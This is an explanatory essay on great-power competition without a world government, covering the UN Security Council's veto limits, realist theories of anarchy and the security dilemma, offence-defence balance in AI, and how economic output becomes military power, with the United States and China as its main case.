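# Strategic competition without a world government: how states seek security through AI chips, economic strength and military advantage

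## What does it mean that no government stands above states?

Strategic competition is the effort of states to gain or keep an edge over rivals in wealth, technology and military strength, usually short of war. Many scholars of international relations have long traced it to the fact that states have no government above them. They argue that a state under attack cannot count on a higher authority for rescue, so it has to maintain its own strength.

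In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* applied this reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI). Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that the chips AI runs on now have a strategic importance like that of uranium in the nuclear era. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People most often apply the argument to the United States and China.

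### What the Security Council can enforce

A shopkeeper whose neighbour breaks in can call the police and sue for the damage. The neighbour cannot opt out of the court, and if he ignores its judgment, bailiffs will come to collect the money. A state whose neighbour invades has no comparable authority to call. The closest is the United Nations Security Council, a body of fifteen states with large powers on paper. Under the United Nations Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, members renounce the threat or use of force against one another (Article 2) and agree to carry out the Council's decisions (Article 25). If the Council finds a threat to the peace, it may tell all members to cut trade, transport and diplomatic ties with the offender. If that is not enough, it may act with air, sea or land forces (Articles 39 to 42).

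The UN Security Council has no soldiers of its own. Article 43 of the Charter commits members to provide forces under special agreements, but no member has ever concluded one, so in practice the Council can only authorise willing states to fight. Any non-procedural decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Boston 25 News' *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* reports that on 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft, and a Russian draft then won only three votes. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council is voting on peaceful settlement, so a permanent member can veto sanctions or force against itself.

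The UN Security Council used this system during the 2026 war over Iran. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Iran responded by striking its Gulf neighbours and largely stopping shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which typically carries a fifth of the world's oil. On 11 March the Council voted 13 to 0, with Russia and China abstaining, to demand that Iran stop. JURIST's *UN Security Council resolution condemns Iran attacks on Gulf nations* describes the resolution as legally binding, but four weeks after the vote the strait was still largely closed.

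Bahrain had meanwhile asked the Council to authorise "all necessary means", the UN's phrase for measures that include military action. Lederer and Amiri (2026) report in *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* that the sponsors first limited the draft to defensive means, then dropped the authorisation and merely encouraged states to coordinate escorts for merchant ships. Russia and China vetoed the weakened draft on 7 April. According to UN News' *Security Council* (2026), their ambassadors objected that the text blamed only Iran and left out the root causes of the war, which Russia said included the American and Israeli attacks. Lederer and Amiri doubted that such a weak text would have affected the war if it had passed.

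Vetoes come from more than one side. In June 2025, the United States vetoed a draft resolution demanding a permanent ceasefire in Gaza (UN Geneva, *US vetoes Security Council resolution demanding permanent ceasefire*, 2025). Since 2022, the General Assembly, where every member has a vote, has had to meet within ten working days of any veto. It can debate the veto but cannot override it. It held another of these debates in October (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026).

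The permanent members sometimes disagree about what the law is. In September 2026 Britain said that UN sanctions on Iran bound every member state, while Russia and China said that the sanctions had lapsed in October 2025. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) adds that the sanctions committee had no chair and could not work.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025), a state can sue another before the Court in The Hague only if both have consented. They can consent in advance to disputes in general, through a clause in a treaty, or for a single dispute. The United States gave its general consent in 1946 and withdrew it in 1985, after Nicaragua had sued over American support for armed rebels. The United States denied that the Court had jurisdiction and stopped taking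 part in the case, but the Court ruled in Nicaragua's favour in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). When a losing state does not comply, the winner can turn to the Security Council, but the United States blocked enforcement there and Nicaragua got no compensation.

When all five permanent members agree or abstain, the UN Security Council can place legal duties on every state and authorise others to enforce them. It cannot coerce one of the five, or a state that one of them chooses to shield. The United States and China both hold a veto, so the Council cannot coerce either of them in their competition with each other.

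### The words for this condition

The political scientist John Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, described a world whose groups live side by side "without being organized into a higher unity". This is usually called anarchy, which means that no authority exists above states to enforce rules or protect them. Anarchy in this sense does not mean disorder. Airliners, for example, cross borders all day under common rules without a world police force to enforce them.

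Self-help means that a state relies for its security on its own means and on allies it cannot fully count on. For example, Bahrain, whose draft failed in the Council, hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet. Theorists such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer hold that anarchy, the absence of a government above states, pushes states into self-help, but they disagree about how much power it leads a state to seek.

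The phrase "balance of power" means both the distribution of strength among states and their tendency to offset whoever grows too strong, as Britain, France and Russia did when they aligned against Germany before 1914. A state that watches this balance will also care about relative gains, or how much one side gains compared with the other. Suppose a trade deal would add 2 per cent to one state's economy and 5 per cent to its rival's. Both would be richer, but the first might still refuse because it fears what the rival could do with its larger gain.

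That fear makes sense because states can turn wealth into weapons. Latent power is the wealth, population and technology that a state can use to build military forces. A country with great shipyards but few warships has a lot of latent naval power.

### The security dilemma

Under self-help, what one state does to be safer can make another less safe and lead it to respond. Herz named this the security dilemma. In his account, it can happen even if nobody wants a fight. A group that fears attack gathers power to escape the power of others, which makes the others feel less secure and prepare for the worst. Since no group in such a world can ever feel entirely secure, groups keep gathering power.

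Missile defence in the Cold War shows how a defensive weapon can threaten another state's security. By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each relied on the threat of retaliation to deter a nuclear attack. The Soviet Union then began to build a ring of interceptor missiles around Moscow to shoot down incoming warheads. These interceptors could not destroy an American city, but American planners had to consider a war in which the Soviet Union struck first, destroyed part of the American arsenal, and used the interceptors against the missiles that survived. If too few warheads got through, the threat of retaliation would no longer deter.

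One answer was to put several warheads on each missile, more than the interceptors could stop, and the United States deployed the first such missiles in 1970. Soviet planners now faced missiles that could each hit several targets, their own launch sites among them. A few years later the Soviet Union deployed multiple-warhead missiles too. By then Moscow had its interceptors, and many more American warheads to stop than when construction began. (The American planners had other motives as well. Several warheads on one missile cost less than several missiles, for instance. The interceptors explain part of the build-up, not all of it.)

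The security dilemma arises because states are unsure of each other's intentions. When a state is bent on conquest, as Nazi Germany was, its neighbours are right to fear it, and they do not provoke a needless spiral by arming. Robert Jervis, who developed the idea in the 1970s, argued that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and nobody can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. The second condition matters a great deal for computing, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are calculating.

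### Chips, training and inference

A modern AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input such as a question. Most of the work is multiplying and adding big tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. An AI chip is a processor designed for such calculations. It has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time, and fast memory to keep them supplied with data. Compute is the computing power available for AI, which analysts measure by the number and speed of the chips.

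Training is the computation that produces a model. To train a language model, a computer goes through an enormous amount of text, predicts each next token (a fragment of a word), measures how far off the prediction was, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model each time someone asks it a question or gives it a task.

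A common rule of thumb shows how the two compare. For a model with *N* parameters, training takes about 6 × *N* arithmetic operations per token of training text, and inference about 2 × *N* per token of output. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and a training text of 10 trillion tokens. Training needs roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An answer of 1,000 tokens needs about 2 × 10¹⁴, which is thirty billion times less. Yet a service that gives a billion such answers a day will have spent as much on inference within a month as it spent on training. (The rule assumes that every parameter takes part in every step. Many newer models use only some of them at a time, which lowers both figures.)

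A state or company needs a great many chips at once to train a leading model, and its stock of chips then limits how many copies of that model it can run at the same time. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize the number of copies because they think a large collection of capable AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, would rival a skilled workforce. A state's power would then depend both on how good its AI systems are and on how many chips it has to run them. Taiwan is central to the production of these chips, so geography also matters in the competition.

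AI chips and models are dual-use, meaning they serve both civilian and military purposes. Much the same arithmetic on a chip can sort holiday photographs or pick out vehicles in satellite images. A model that helps a bank find and repair flaws in its software can also find those flaws for an attacker. A government could therefore divert some of the computing power that a company bought for a chatbot to military work. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues think the popular comparison of AI with electricity leaves out the danger, and they prefer to compare it with nuclear, chemical and biological technology.

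### The argument applied to AI

The case for competition is a chain of claims, each of which can be tested against evidence. No central authority protects states and help from others is uncertain, so states put their own strength first and try not to fall behind rivals. AI may change the sources of that strength, because it could do the work of a labour force and produce weapons that let one state dominate others. Access to advanced AI, and to the chips that run it, may then decide how powerful a state is. States therefore compete for AI to protect themselves, even if none of them wants to dominate.

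## Does the absence of a world government force states to rely on their own strength?

Realism is a family of theories in international relations that explain states' behavior mainly by their power and their fear of one another. Structural realists trace that fear to the situation states are in, rather than to greedy or cruel leaders. Their critics mostly agree that no world government exists, but the two sides disagree about what else must be true before competition follows.

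### Waltz: states seek enough security

Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist who founded the structural school, set out his version in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). It runs roughly like this:

1. No authority above states can protect them or enforce their agreements.
2. Every state wants at least to survive, and some may want much more.
3. States that neglect their own security suffer for it, and other states copy the ones that do well.
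4. Therefore states tend to rely on their own means, to watch how strong they are compared with others, and to offset any state that grows too strong.

Waltz borrowed this form of argument from economics. A firm's owner may care about profit, prestige or his employees, but a firm that loses money for long enough closes, so the firms that remain are mostly ones that behaved as if profit came first. Similarly, Waltz did not have to assume that leaders calculate well, because leaders who ignore the balance of power get their states into trouble and others learn from that.

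He concluded that a state's first concern is to keep its position, and that extra power helps only up to a point. A state that becomes very strong alarms the others, and they ally against it.

The comparison with firms has a weak spot, which Waltz acknowledged: firms fail all the time, but states rarely die. Since 1945 conquerors have erased very few states from the map. If careless states usually survive, they have less reason than firms do to imitate the careful ones. (The pressure may be greater on great powers, which were Waltz's main subject and which have no stronger protector to lean on.)

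### Mearsheimer: states seek as much power as they can get

Mearsheimer reached a harsher conclusion in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He started from five assumptions:

1. No authority stands above states.
2. Every great power has some military capacity to attack others.
3. No state can be certain what other states intend, now or in the future.
4. Survival is the first goal of every great power.
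5. Great powers are rational, in that they think about how to survive given what others might do.

He derived three kinds of behaviour from them. Great powers fear each other, because any of them could attack and none can be sure the others won't. They rely on themselves, because nobody has to help them. And they try to gain as much power as possible at each other's expense, because other states are least likely to attack the strongest one.

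Waltz thought a state should stop seeking power once it had enough. Mearsheimer replied that nobody can know how much is enough, because a lead that looks ample today may be gone in twenty years. He thought a state would be safest if it dominated the world, but that oceans make it too hard to move armies against distant great powers. In his view, the best a state can realistically do is dominate its own region and prevent any rival from dominating another.

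Barry Posen's review of the book in *The National Interest*, "The Best Defense", describes the split using the economist Herbert Simon's term "satisfice", which means to settle for a result that is good enough. Defensive realists think that states satisfice, while offensive realists think that they maximise.

Even on Mearsheimer's theory, however, a power-maximising state that is uncertain about a rival still has to consider what it would lose by attacking or racing, and how others would respond. In an interview, *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), he said that, as an American, he would ideally want only the United States to have nuclear weapons. Yet he had opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq, because he expected a disaster and thought that containing even a nuclear-armed Iraq would be better. He also thought that the war had made Iran and North Korea redouble their efforts to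 get nuclear weapons.

Mearsheimer has not softened his main claim. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), he traces great-power competition through the past 226 years and calls it endemic to the modern system of industrialised nation-states.

### What the critics deny

Randall Schweller argued that competition begins when some state wants more than it has, so its cause is ambition rather than the absence of a world government. If every state wanted only to survive, none would attack and none would have anything to fear. Schweller compared this to a world that has never known crime, where the idea of security would mean nothing.

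Mearsheimer accepts the point. In *Conversations in International Relations* he uses it against Waltz, whose theory he describes as resting on only two assumptions, anarchy and the desire to survive. He adds uncertainty about intentions, so that states need only think it possible that one of them is revisionist, meaning that it wants to change the existing order in its own favour. (This is a little unfair to Waltz, who did allow that states' aims range from survival up to world domination.)

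But once fear depends on a possible aggressor, it should also depend on how likely that aggressor is. Portugal cannot rule out a Spanish invasion fifty years from now, but it does not arm against one. In *Dueling Realisms* (1997), Stephen Brooks criticized structural realists for reasoning from the mere possibility of attack when governments also weigh its probability.

Alexander Wendt, in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), denied that self-help follows from anarchy. Two states that meet for the first time have no particular reason to expect the worst. One makes a gesture, the other interprets it and responds, and over many rounds they come to see each other as friends or enemies. That history shapes what each wants. Wendt pointed out that British missiles had a different significance for the United States than Soviet missiles did, though both could destroy American cities.

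Wendt also conceded that a single predatory state can force its neighbours into self-help, and that states that have lived in self-help for a long time find it hard to leave, because the first one to trust the others takes a risk. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, replied that thinkers of this kind cannot explain why peaceful ideas should replace warlike ones rather than the reverse. The United States and China have been suspicious of each other for decades, so Wendt's argument gives little reason to expect trust soon, though it does give a reason to doubt that their suspicion is permanent.

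Both sides cite the end of the Cold War as evidence. Mearsheimer's interviewers suggested to him that Mikhail Gorbachev had cut the forces the Soviet Union would need for a surprise attack, and that Western governments gradually found it hard to keep believing it was hiding aggressive aims. Mearsheimer answered that the West relaxed because the Soviet Union had collapsed and could no longer threaten it. The order of events supports the interviewers. In 1987 Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles, and in December 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 troops. The communist governments of Eastern Europe didn't fall until 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. But the Soviet economy was already in trouble when Gorbachev offered these cuts, and a stronger Soviet Union might never have offered them.

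In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane accepted that states are selfish and have no government above them, but argued that they can still rely on agreements. Institutions, by which he meant standing rules and the organisations that go with them, can support agreements without a world police force. They help members see who is keeping a bargain, and they tie each bargain to later ones, so a government that cheats finds it harder to get another deal.

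Mearsheimer replied that institutions mostly reflect the interests of their strongest members and have little influence of their own. The Security Council's inability to act against a permanent member fits that view, but NATO fits it less well. In 1990, when NATO had 16 members, Mearsheimer suggested that it might disintegrate once the Soviet threat had gone. By 2024 it had 32. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz responded to claims that realism was obsolete by arguing that a theory stops applying only when the conditions it describes have changed. He attributed NATO's survival to American power and wishes. That explanation may well be right, but if the theory is confirmed whether an alliance dissolves or doubles in size, it is hard to see what would count against it.

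In *Realists as Optimists* (1994), Charles Glaser accepted nearly all of the realists' premises but argued that a state can look after itself without having to compete. He thought realists dwelt on the risk that a partner would cheat and overlooked the risks of competition. A state may lose the arms race it starts. It may also frighten its rival into arming, or into striking first in a crisis, and end up less safe. A self-interested state may therefore choose to limit arms by agreement or build only defensive ones. Glaser called his view "contingent" realism because the right policy depends on circumstances, and Glenn Snyder's review article *Mearsheimer's World* lists it among the competing schools of realism.

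Mearsheimer takes this argument more seriously than the others. He grants that a state could in theory show peaceful intentions by building only defensive weapons, and that proof that states can communicate their intentions would deal his theory "a mortal blow". But he objects that in practice nobody can reliably tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, which may be true of only some weapons.

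### Jervis's four worlds

Robert Jervis had already based a theory on that difference in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He asked two questions about the military technology of any given time.

One factor is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has it when a state can destroy the other's army and take its territory more easily than it can protect its own. Jervis suggested two tests. The first is whether a defender has to spend more than a dollar to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces it could use to attack. If so, attack has the advantage. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it would be better to strike first or to wait. If striking first is better, attack has the advantage.

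The other question is whether a state can protect itself with weapons and deployments that do not also threaten its neighbours. Combining the possible answers to the two questions gives four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| States cannot tell offensive from defensive arms | The most dangerous world. A state that wants only safety has to arm as an aggressor would, and in a crisis it has reason to strike first. | The security dilemma exists but is mild. States alarm each other when they arm, yet all of them can be reasonably safe at once. |
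| States can tell them apart | Arms reveal aims, so peaceful states get some warning. But aggression is tempting, and a peaceful state may need offensive arms itself. | The safest world. A state can buy defensive arms, which protect it and show that it does not plan to attack. |

Jervis thought that the world in which defence has the advantage but states cannot tell defensive arms from offensive ones came closest to most periods of history. Fortresses and rough ground usually favour the defender, but states back their fortresses with mobile armies, which can also invade. Secure nuclear arsenals do not stop an attack, but they work like a strong defence because the victim can still retaliate, which makes conquest pointless.

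None of the four worlds has a government above states, so anarchy cannot explain why states are much safer in one than in another.

Beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can matter as much as which one actually does. In 1914 the general staffs of Europe's great powers planned for a short war that the attacker would win, and those plans gave governments a reason to mobilise early. Machine guns and trenches then gave the defender the advantage for most of the next four years.

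### Where AI belongs in the table

With AI, it is easier to judge whether offence and defence can be told apart than which has the advantage. AI chips are dual-use, so states can hardly distinguish offensive from defensive computing power. Even inspections would not help much, because the owner of a data centre can replace its software in minutes. An inspector who watches it train a medical model learns little about what it will run later. A government buying chips for its hospitals and banks therefore has no simple way to prove it, and a cautious rival will count the chips as possible military strength.

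States also struggle to judge each other's AI capabilities. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead. One may also have hacked the other without its knowledge. Both could then enter a war expecting to win. This uncertainty about capabilities adds to the uncertainty about rivals' intentions on which Mearsheimer's argument relies.

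Whether AI favours attack or defence probably depends on what states use it for and how much they use it. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that in simple models of ground invasion and cyberattack, when both sides invest more, the extra investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later. This bears on AI because many of its uses let states do more of what they already do, such as searching software for flaws.

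On a long border with very few soldiers on either side, the attacker has too few troops to take much territory. With somewhat larger armies, the attacker can gather enough troops at one point to push through a gap. If both armies keep growing, the defender can eventually man the whole front and close the gaps.

Software works in a similar way. Suppose a program has ten unknown flaws, and an attacker and a defender search it equally hard, so that each has the same chance *p* of finding any given flaw. The attacker can use only flaws that it finds and the defender misses, so each flaw is usable with probability *p* × (1 − *p*). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is then 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰. If each side finds only 1 per cent of the flaws, that chance is about 9 per cent. It rises to 94 per cent when each side finds half of them, and falls back to 9 per cent when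 each finds 99 per cent, because the defender has then found and repaired nearly everything the attacker could have used.

This example, a simplified version of their reasoning, favors the defender. It assumes that both sides have equally good tools, that the defender installs every fix in time, and that programmers add no new flaws. In practice, hospitals and water companies often run old software for years. An attacker with a much better model than the defender's would also do better than in this example.

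Rendall and colleagues report the worry that other uses of AI could favour attackers by helping states or terrorists invent new biological weapons, and more investment by both sides might not remove that advantage. They add that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to attack in a crisis. So although AI as a whole belongs in the row of Jervis's table where nobody can tell offensive from defensive arms, it has no fixed place within that row. Some uses may pass through the most dangerous of his four worlds before reaching a safer one.

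### When relative gains matter

Waltz and Mearsheimer both expect states to turn down profitable deals that would profit a rival more. Yet many rivals trade, which they would hardly do if anarchy always had this effect. Robert Powell explained why in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991). The states in his model care only about how well off they end up. They worry about a rival's larger gain when the rival could use it to attack them and benefit from the war. When war would do an attacker more harm than good, states stop worrying about the larger gain and can cooperate.

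In a hypothetical case, state A has a strength of 100 and state B a strength of 80. A trade would add 10 to A and 20 to B, bringing them to 110 and 100. A would be richer, but its lead would shrink from 20 to 10.

Suppose that A holds a territory worth 100 to either of them, and that B's chance of winning it in a war equals B's share of their combined strength. That chance is 80/180, or 44 per cent, without the trade and 100/210, or 48 per cent, with it. A war is therefore worth about 44 to B without the trade and about 48 with it, minus B's losses from the fighting. A's best response depends on the size of those losses.

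| Cost of war to each side | Does B attack without the trade? | Does B attack with it? | What A should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | No | Accept, and gain 10 |
| 46 | No | Yes | Refuse, because it would gain 10 and expect to lose about 94 |
| 30 | Yes | Yes | Accept, because it gains 10 and its expected loss grows by only about 3 |

A has a reason to refuse the trade only if it would cause B to attack, which in this case happens when the cost of war is between 44 and 48. This range would be wider if a small change in strength greatly changed the odds of victory.

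Even at a cost of 46, A could also avoid war by taking the trade and handing B land worth 2. B expects to gain slightly less than that from war, and A would still be 8 better off. Anarchy does harm here because no court could hold B to the bargain, so A would have to trust B not to demand more later.

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so an all-out war between them would destroy far more than any trade could bring in. By Powell's reasoning, this weakens the general case for refusing deals with a nuclear-armed rival. A state may still have reason to refuse if the rival might use its gains for actions short of all-out war, such as a blockade or a cyberattack, or to weaken the state's ability to retaliate, which would make war less destructive for the rival. Disputes over selling AI chips to China depend on how likely these two uses are.

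Duncan Snidal showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that worries about relative gains matter most when only two states are involved. When many states trade, one that refuses a deal with a rival may fall behind all the others that accept it.

### What follows from anarchy alone

Without a world government, no state has guaranteed protection, and a state that depends entirely on the goodwill of others takes a risk. Some states accept that risk, such as Iceland, which has no army and relies on NATO and a defence agreement with the United States. A great power has no comparable protector, so the argument for self-reliance is strongest for the United States and China.

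The absence of a world government does not imply that other states are hostile, that more power is always safer, or that arming works better than restraint. Britain and the United States had no government above them in 1895, when a dispute over Venezuela's border led to talk of war between them. They still have none, but neither now prepares to fight the other, so something else must explain the change.

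Like Waltz, Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to preserve their relative power. They attribute the competition to necessity, not a desire for dominance, but anarchy alone does not show that competition is necessary. A state has other options if defence has the advantage, if rivals can check how each other's chips are used, or if war would be so destructive that a rival could not use its gains against that state.

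Schweller's objection applies to the claim about dominance. If every government wanted only to be safe, and all of them knew it, none would need to compete. Competition for safety therefore requires at least a suspicion that some government wants to dominate. Hendrycks and colleagues give a reason for that suspicion when they warn that AI might give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power, with its rivals at its mercy. A government that wanted such a monopoly would buy chips and train large models as fast as it could. A government that only feared a rival would get there first might do the same, and the two would look much alike to other states. How much either has to fear depends on whether a lead in AI would bring wealth and weapons on that scale, which no theory of anarchy can establish.

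## How has economic strength been turned into military power in the past?

Wealth turns into military power in steps, and states have failed at every one of them. An economy produces goods and services, whose total value in a year is its gross domestic product (GDP). The population consumes a large part of that output, and the state taxes or borrows what it can from the surplus. It spends the money on soldiers and weapons, and its military power then depends on how well its commanders use them.

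Suppose two countries each produce 1,000 units a year. The first has 400 people and the second has 100, and everyone needs 2 units a year to live. The first country has a surplus of 200 and the second has 800. If each government can take half of its country's surplus, the second can pay for forces four times as large as the first's, although their economies are the same size.

Governments also differ in how much of the surplus they can take. In the eighteenth century France had more than twice Britain's population, but Britain borrowed more cheaply because lenders trusted Parliament to raise the taxes that would repay them. Britain spent the money on its navy and on subsidies to allies who fought France on land.

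### Kennedy's thesis and the Second World War

The historian Paul Kennedy traced how states turned wealth into military power over five centuries in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). He argued that economies grow at different speeds and that military strength follows, often decades later. In long wars between coalitions, the side with more productive resources has usually won. But a state that spends too much on its forces neglects the investment its future wealth depends on, a danger he called "imperial overstretch". Many American readers took this as a warning about the United States. The Soviet Union, which spent a much larger share of its output on arms than the United States did, broke up in 1991.

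The Second World War is a good test of the claim about long wars, because economic historians have figures for both sides. Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, concluded that skill and surprise gave Germany and Japan their early victories, and that from 1942 the larger Allied economies wore them down. If the United States and the Soviet Union count as Allies throughout, the Allied great powers had 2.4 times the GDP of the Axis in 1938, 2.0 times in 1941 and 3.1 times in 1944. (The last figure includes a correction. The book overstated Soviet output because of a spreadsheet error, which Harrison acknowledges in *Economics of WW2*, his data page.)

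Neither the Soviet Union nor the United States was at war with Germany before 1941. In 1938 Britain and France, excluding their empires, had only 70 per cent of the combined GDP of Germany, Austria, Italy and Japan. The Axis created much of its own economic disadvantage by attacking the Soviet Union and the United States.

The difference in weapons was mostly larger than the difference in GDP. The table below gives Harrison's totals for the great powers from 1942 to 1944.

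| Weapons produced, 1942–44 | Allies | Axis | Allied advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifles and carbines | 22.7 million | 8.5 million | 2.7 to 1 |
| Machine guns | 4.2 million | 1.3 million | 3.2 to 1 |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 184,200 | 39,600 | 4.7 to 1 |
| Combat aircraft | 299,500 | 114,600 | 2.6 to 1 |
| Major naval vessels | 7,461 | 1,359 | 5.5 to 1 |

Over those three years Allied GDP was about 2.5 times Axis GDP. The Allies also got more tanks and ships out of each unit of output, even though the United States and Britain devoted smaller shares of their income to the war than Germany did. This was partly because Allied factories turned out a few standard designs in huge numbers, while German industry relied on skilled craftsmen and kept improving its products, so it made better weapons but fewer of them. Germany only began to change over to mass production in 1942 and 1943.

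According to *Resource mobilization for World War II*, Raymond Goldsmith, who had led economic planning at the US War Production Board, wrote in 1946 that the production figures probably captured the story of the war "in its essentials". They fit the Soviet victory on the eastern front better than GDP does. Soviet GDP was only about 70 per cent of Germany's in 1942 and 1943, yet between 1942 and 1944 the Soviet Union built 77,500 tanks and self-propelled guns to Germany's 35,200, and 84,800 combat aircraft to Germany's 65,000.

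During the Second World War, the Soviet government moved 44 per cent of national output from civilian to military use in two years. Harrison attributes this to coercion, leadership, national feeling, central planning and a system that prevented farmers from withholding food from the towns. The Soviet Union also received Allied aid and left strategic bombing and sea power largely to its partners, whom Germany also had to fight. But the Russian Empire, which was also large and poor, had collapsed in the First World War, so state control of the economy was probably decisive.

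If Kennedy is right, a lead in AI would strengthen a country's military mainly by making its whole economy grow faster for many years. That lead would matter most in a long war, because a short one depends on the forces that exist when it starts. A government that spent heavily on military AI at the expense of the rest of its economy would repeat the mistake he warned about.

### Why total output misleads

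A larger economy does not guarantee victory, as China's war with Japan after 1937 shows. In Harrison's figures, China without Manchuria had a GDP of about $320 billion in 1938, measured in 1990 prices, against $232 billion for Japan and its colonies. It also had three times their population. But its output per head was less than half that of the Japanese empire, and its economy disintegrated under attack. In a poor country, most people farm and eat much of what they grow. When war disrupts trade, the towns have little to offer the farmers, who stop selling them food.

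Conquerors found it harder to extract resources from poorer economies. During the Second World War, Germany took 30 to 40 per cent of the wartime output of occupied France, the Netherlands and Norway, but got far less from most of the poorer territories in the east. France alone provided as much food as all of the occupied Soviet Union.

Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, argued that scholars should therefore measure a country's net resources, by subtracting its liabilities from its assets. A country has to feed and care for its people, keep order among them and pay for what its factories use up, and a large, poor country spends most of its output this way. Governments have not kept such accounts for the past two centuries, so Beckley used a substitute, GDP multiplied by GDP per head:

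GDP × (GDP ÷ population) = GDP² ÷ population

By this measure Japan's empire was 1.6 times as strong as China in 1938, although its economy was smaller.

Beckley tested the measure on long rivalries in which one state had the larger economy and the other the larger net resources. He also found that the measure predicted the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over 200 years better than gross measures such as GDP. When he substituted it for the measure of power used in recent studies from leading journals, most of the studies fitted their data better. Many of them had used an index that adds up population, steel, energy use and military forces, by which China overtook the United States in the 1990s.

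Beckley uses nineteenth-century China and Britain as one of his cases. According to the economic historian Angus Maddison, China's GDP in 1870 was about $190 billion in 1990 prices and Britain's about $100 billion. Output per head was $530 in China and $3,190 in Britain. China was therefore almost twice as strong by GDP, but Britain was about three times as strong by Beckley's measure, which multiplies GDP by output per head. The Qing dynasty had some 800,000 soldiers on paper, but it scattered most of them in garrisons to keep order across the empire, and it collected only a few per cent of national output in tax. Britain defeated it in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842 with an expedition of at most 20,000 men.

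Beckley's measure of power, GDP multiplied by GDP per capita, does not fit the timing of Britain's victory over China in the First Opium War. On Maddison's estimates, China was still about twice as strong as Britain by this measure in 1820, and the two were level in 1850, eight years after Britain had won. Steamships, better guns and Qing disorganisation explain the victory better than any measure of national income.

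### The United States and China by Beckley's measure

The choice of prices heavily affects the comparison between today's two largest powers. The table uses the International Monetary Fund's October 2025 estimates for that year. Market exchange rates show what each economy could buy abroad. Purchasing-power parity adjusts for local prices, since it costs less in China to get a haircut or employ a soldier.

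| | United States | China | US figure divided by China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At market exchange rates** | | | |
| GDP | $30.6 trillion | $19.4 trillion | 1.6 |
| GDP per head | $89,600 | $13,800 | 6.5 |
| GDP × GDP per head | | | about 10 |
| **At purchasing-power parity** | | | |
| GDP | $30.6 trillion | $41.0 trillion | 0.75 |
| GDP per head | $89,600 | $29,200 | 3.1 |
| GDP × GDP per head | | | about 2.3 |

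The United States leads at both local and world prices, but a tenfold lead would justify very different policies from a twofold lead. Neither set of prices alone is right for measuring military power, because China pays local wages to its soldiers and shipbuilders but world prices for imported oil and chips.

Beckley's measure has other weaknesses. By the same IMF figures, Switzerland would be more than nine times as strong as India, which has nuclear weapons and over a million soldiers. Germany would have been 2.3 times as strong as the Soviet Union in 1938. The measure also treats all output alike, although shipyards are more useful in a war than insurance companies. This matters when comparing China with the United States, because China accounts for nearly 30 per cent of the world's manufacturing and the United States for well under 20. Beckley's basic point still holds, because a state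 has to feed its people before it can arm them, but his formula only roughly estimates how much that costs.

By this measure, AI would increase a country's power faster than its output. If a country's GDP rose by 10 per cent while its population stayed the same, its score would rise by 21 per cent. The squaring exaggerates the effect, but AI could still increase power faster than output. An AI agent doing a clerk's work would need electricity and a share of a chip, but no food, housing or pension, so more of what it produced might be surplus.

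### Why rich states fail to adopt or copy weapons

A state with a large surplus can still spend it on the wrong forces. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argued that whether a state adopts a new way of fighting depends on how much the method costs and how much the armed forces must reorganise to use it. He called a state's ability to meet both demands its adoption capacity.

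Rich states keep their advantage when a military innovation is mainly expensive, but a newer and more flexible force can overtake them when it mainly requires reorganisation. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both money and reorganisation. Britain pioneered them during the First World War, but by 1942 the American and Japanese navies used them far better, as the core of a fleet instead of as scouts for battleships. Nuclear weapons cost a lot but require less reorganisation than carriers. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing but requires a lot of reorganisation, and the Provisional IRA, which had its own well-established methods, never adopted it.

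Horowitz applied this reasoning to AI in a 2018 article, which Ding and Dafoe quote and dispute in *Engines of Power* (2021). He expected AI to spread quickly and narrow the gap between the United States, China and others if companies drove progress and armed forces used much the same algorithms as civilians. He thought this might not happen if the most important military uses came only from military research, or if computing cost so much that only the wealthiest countries could afford the best systems.

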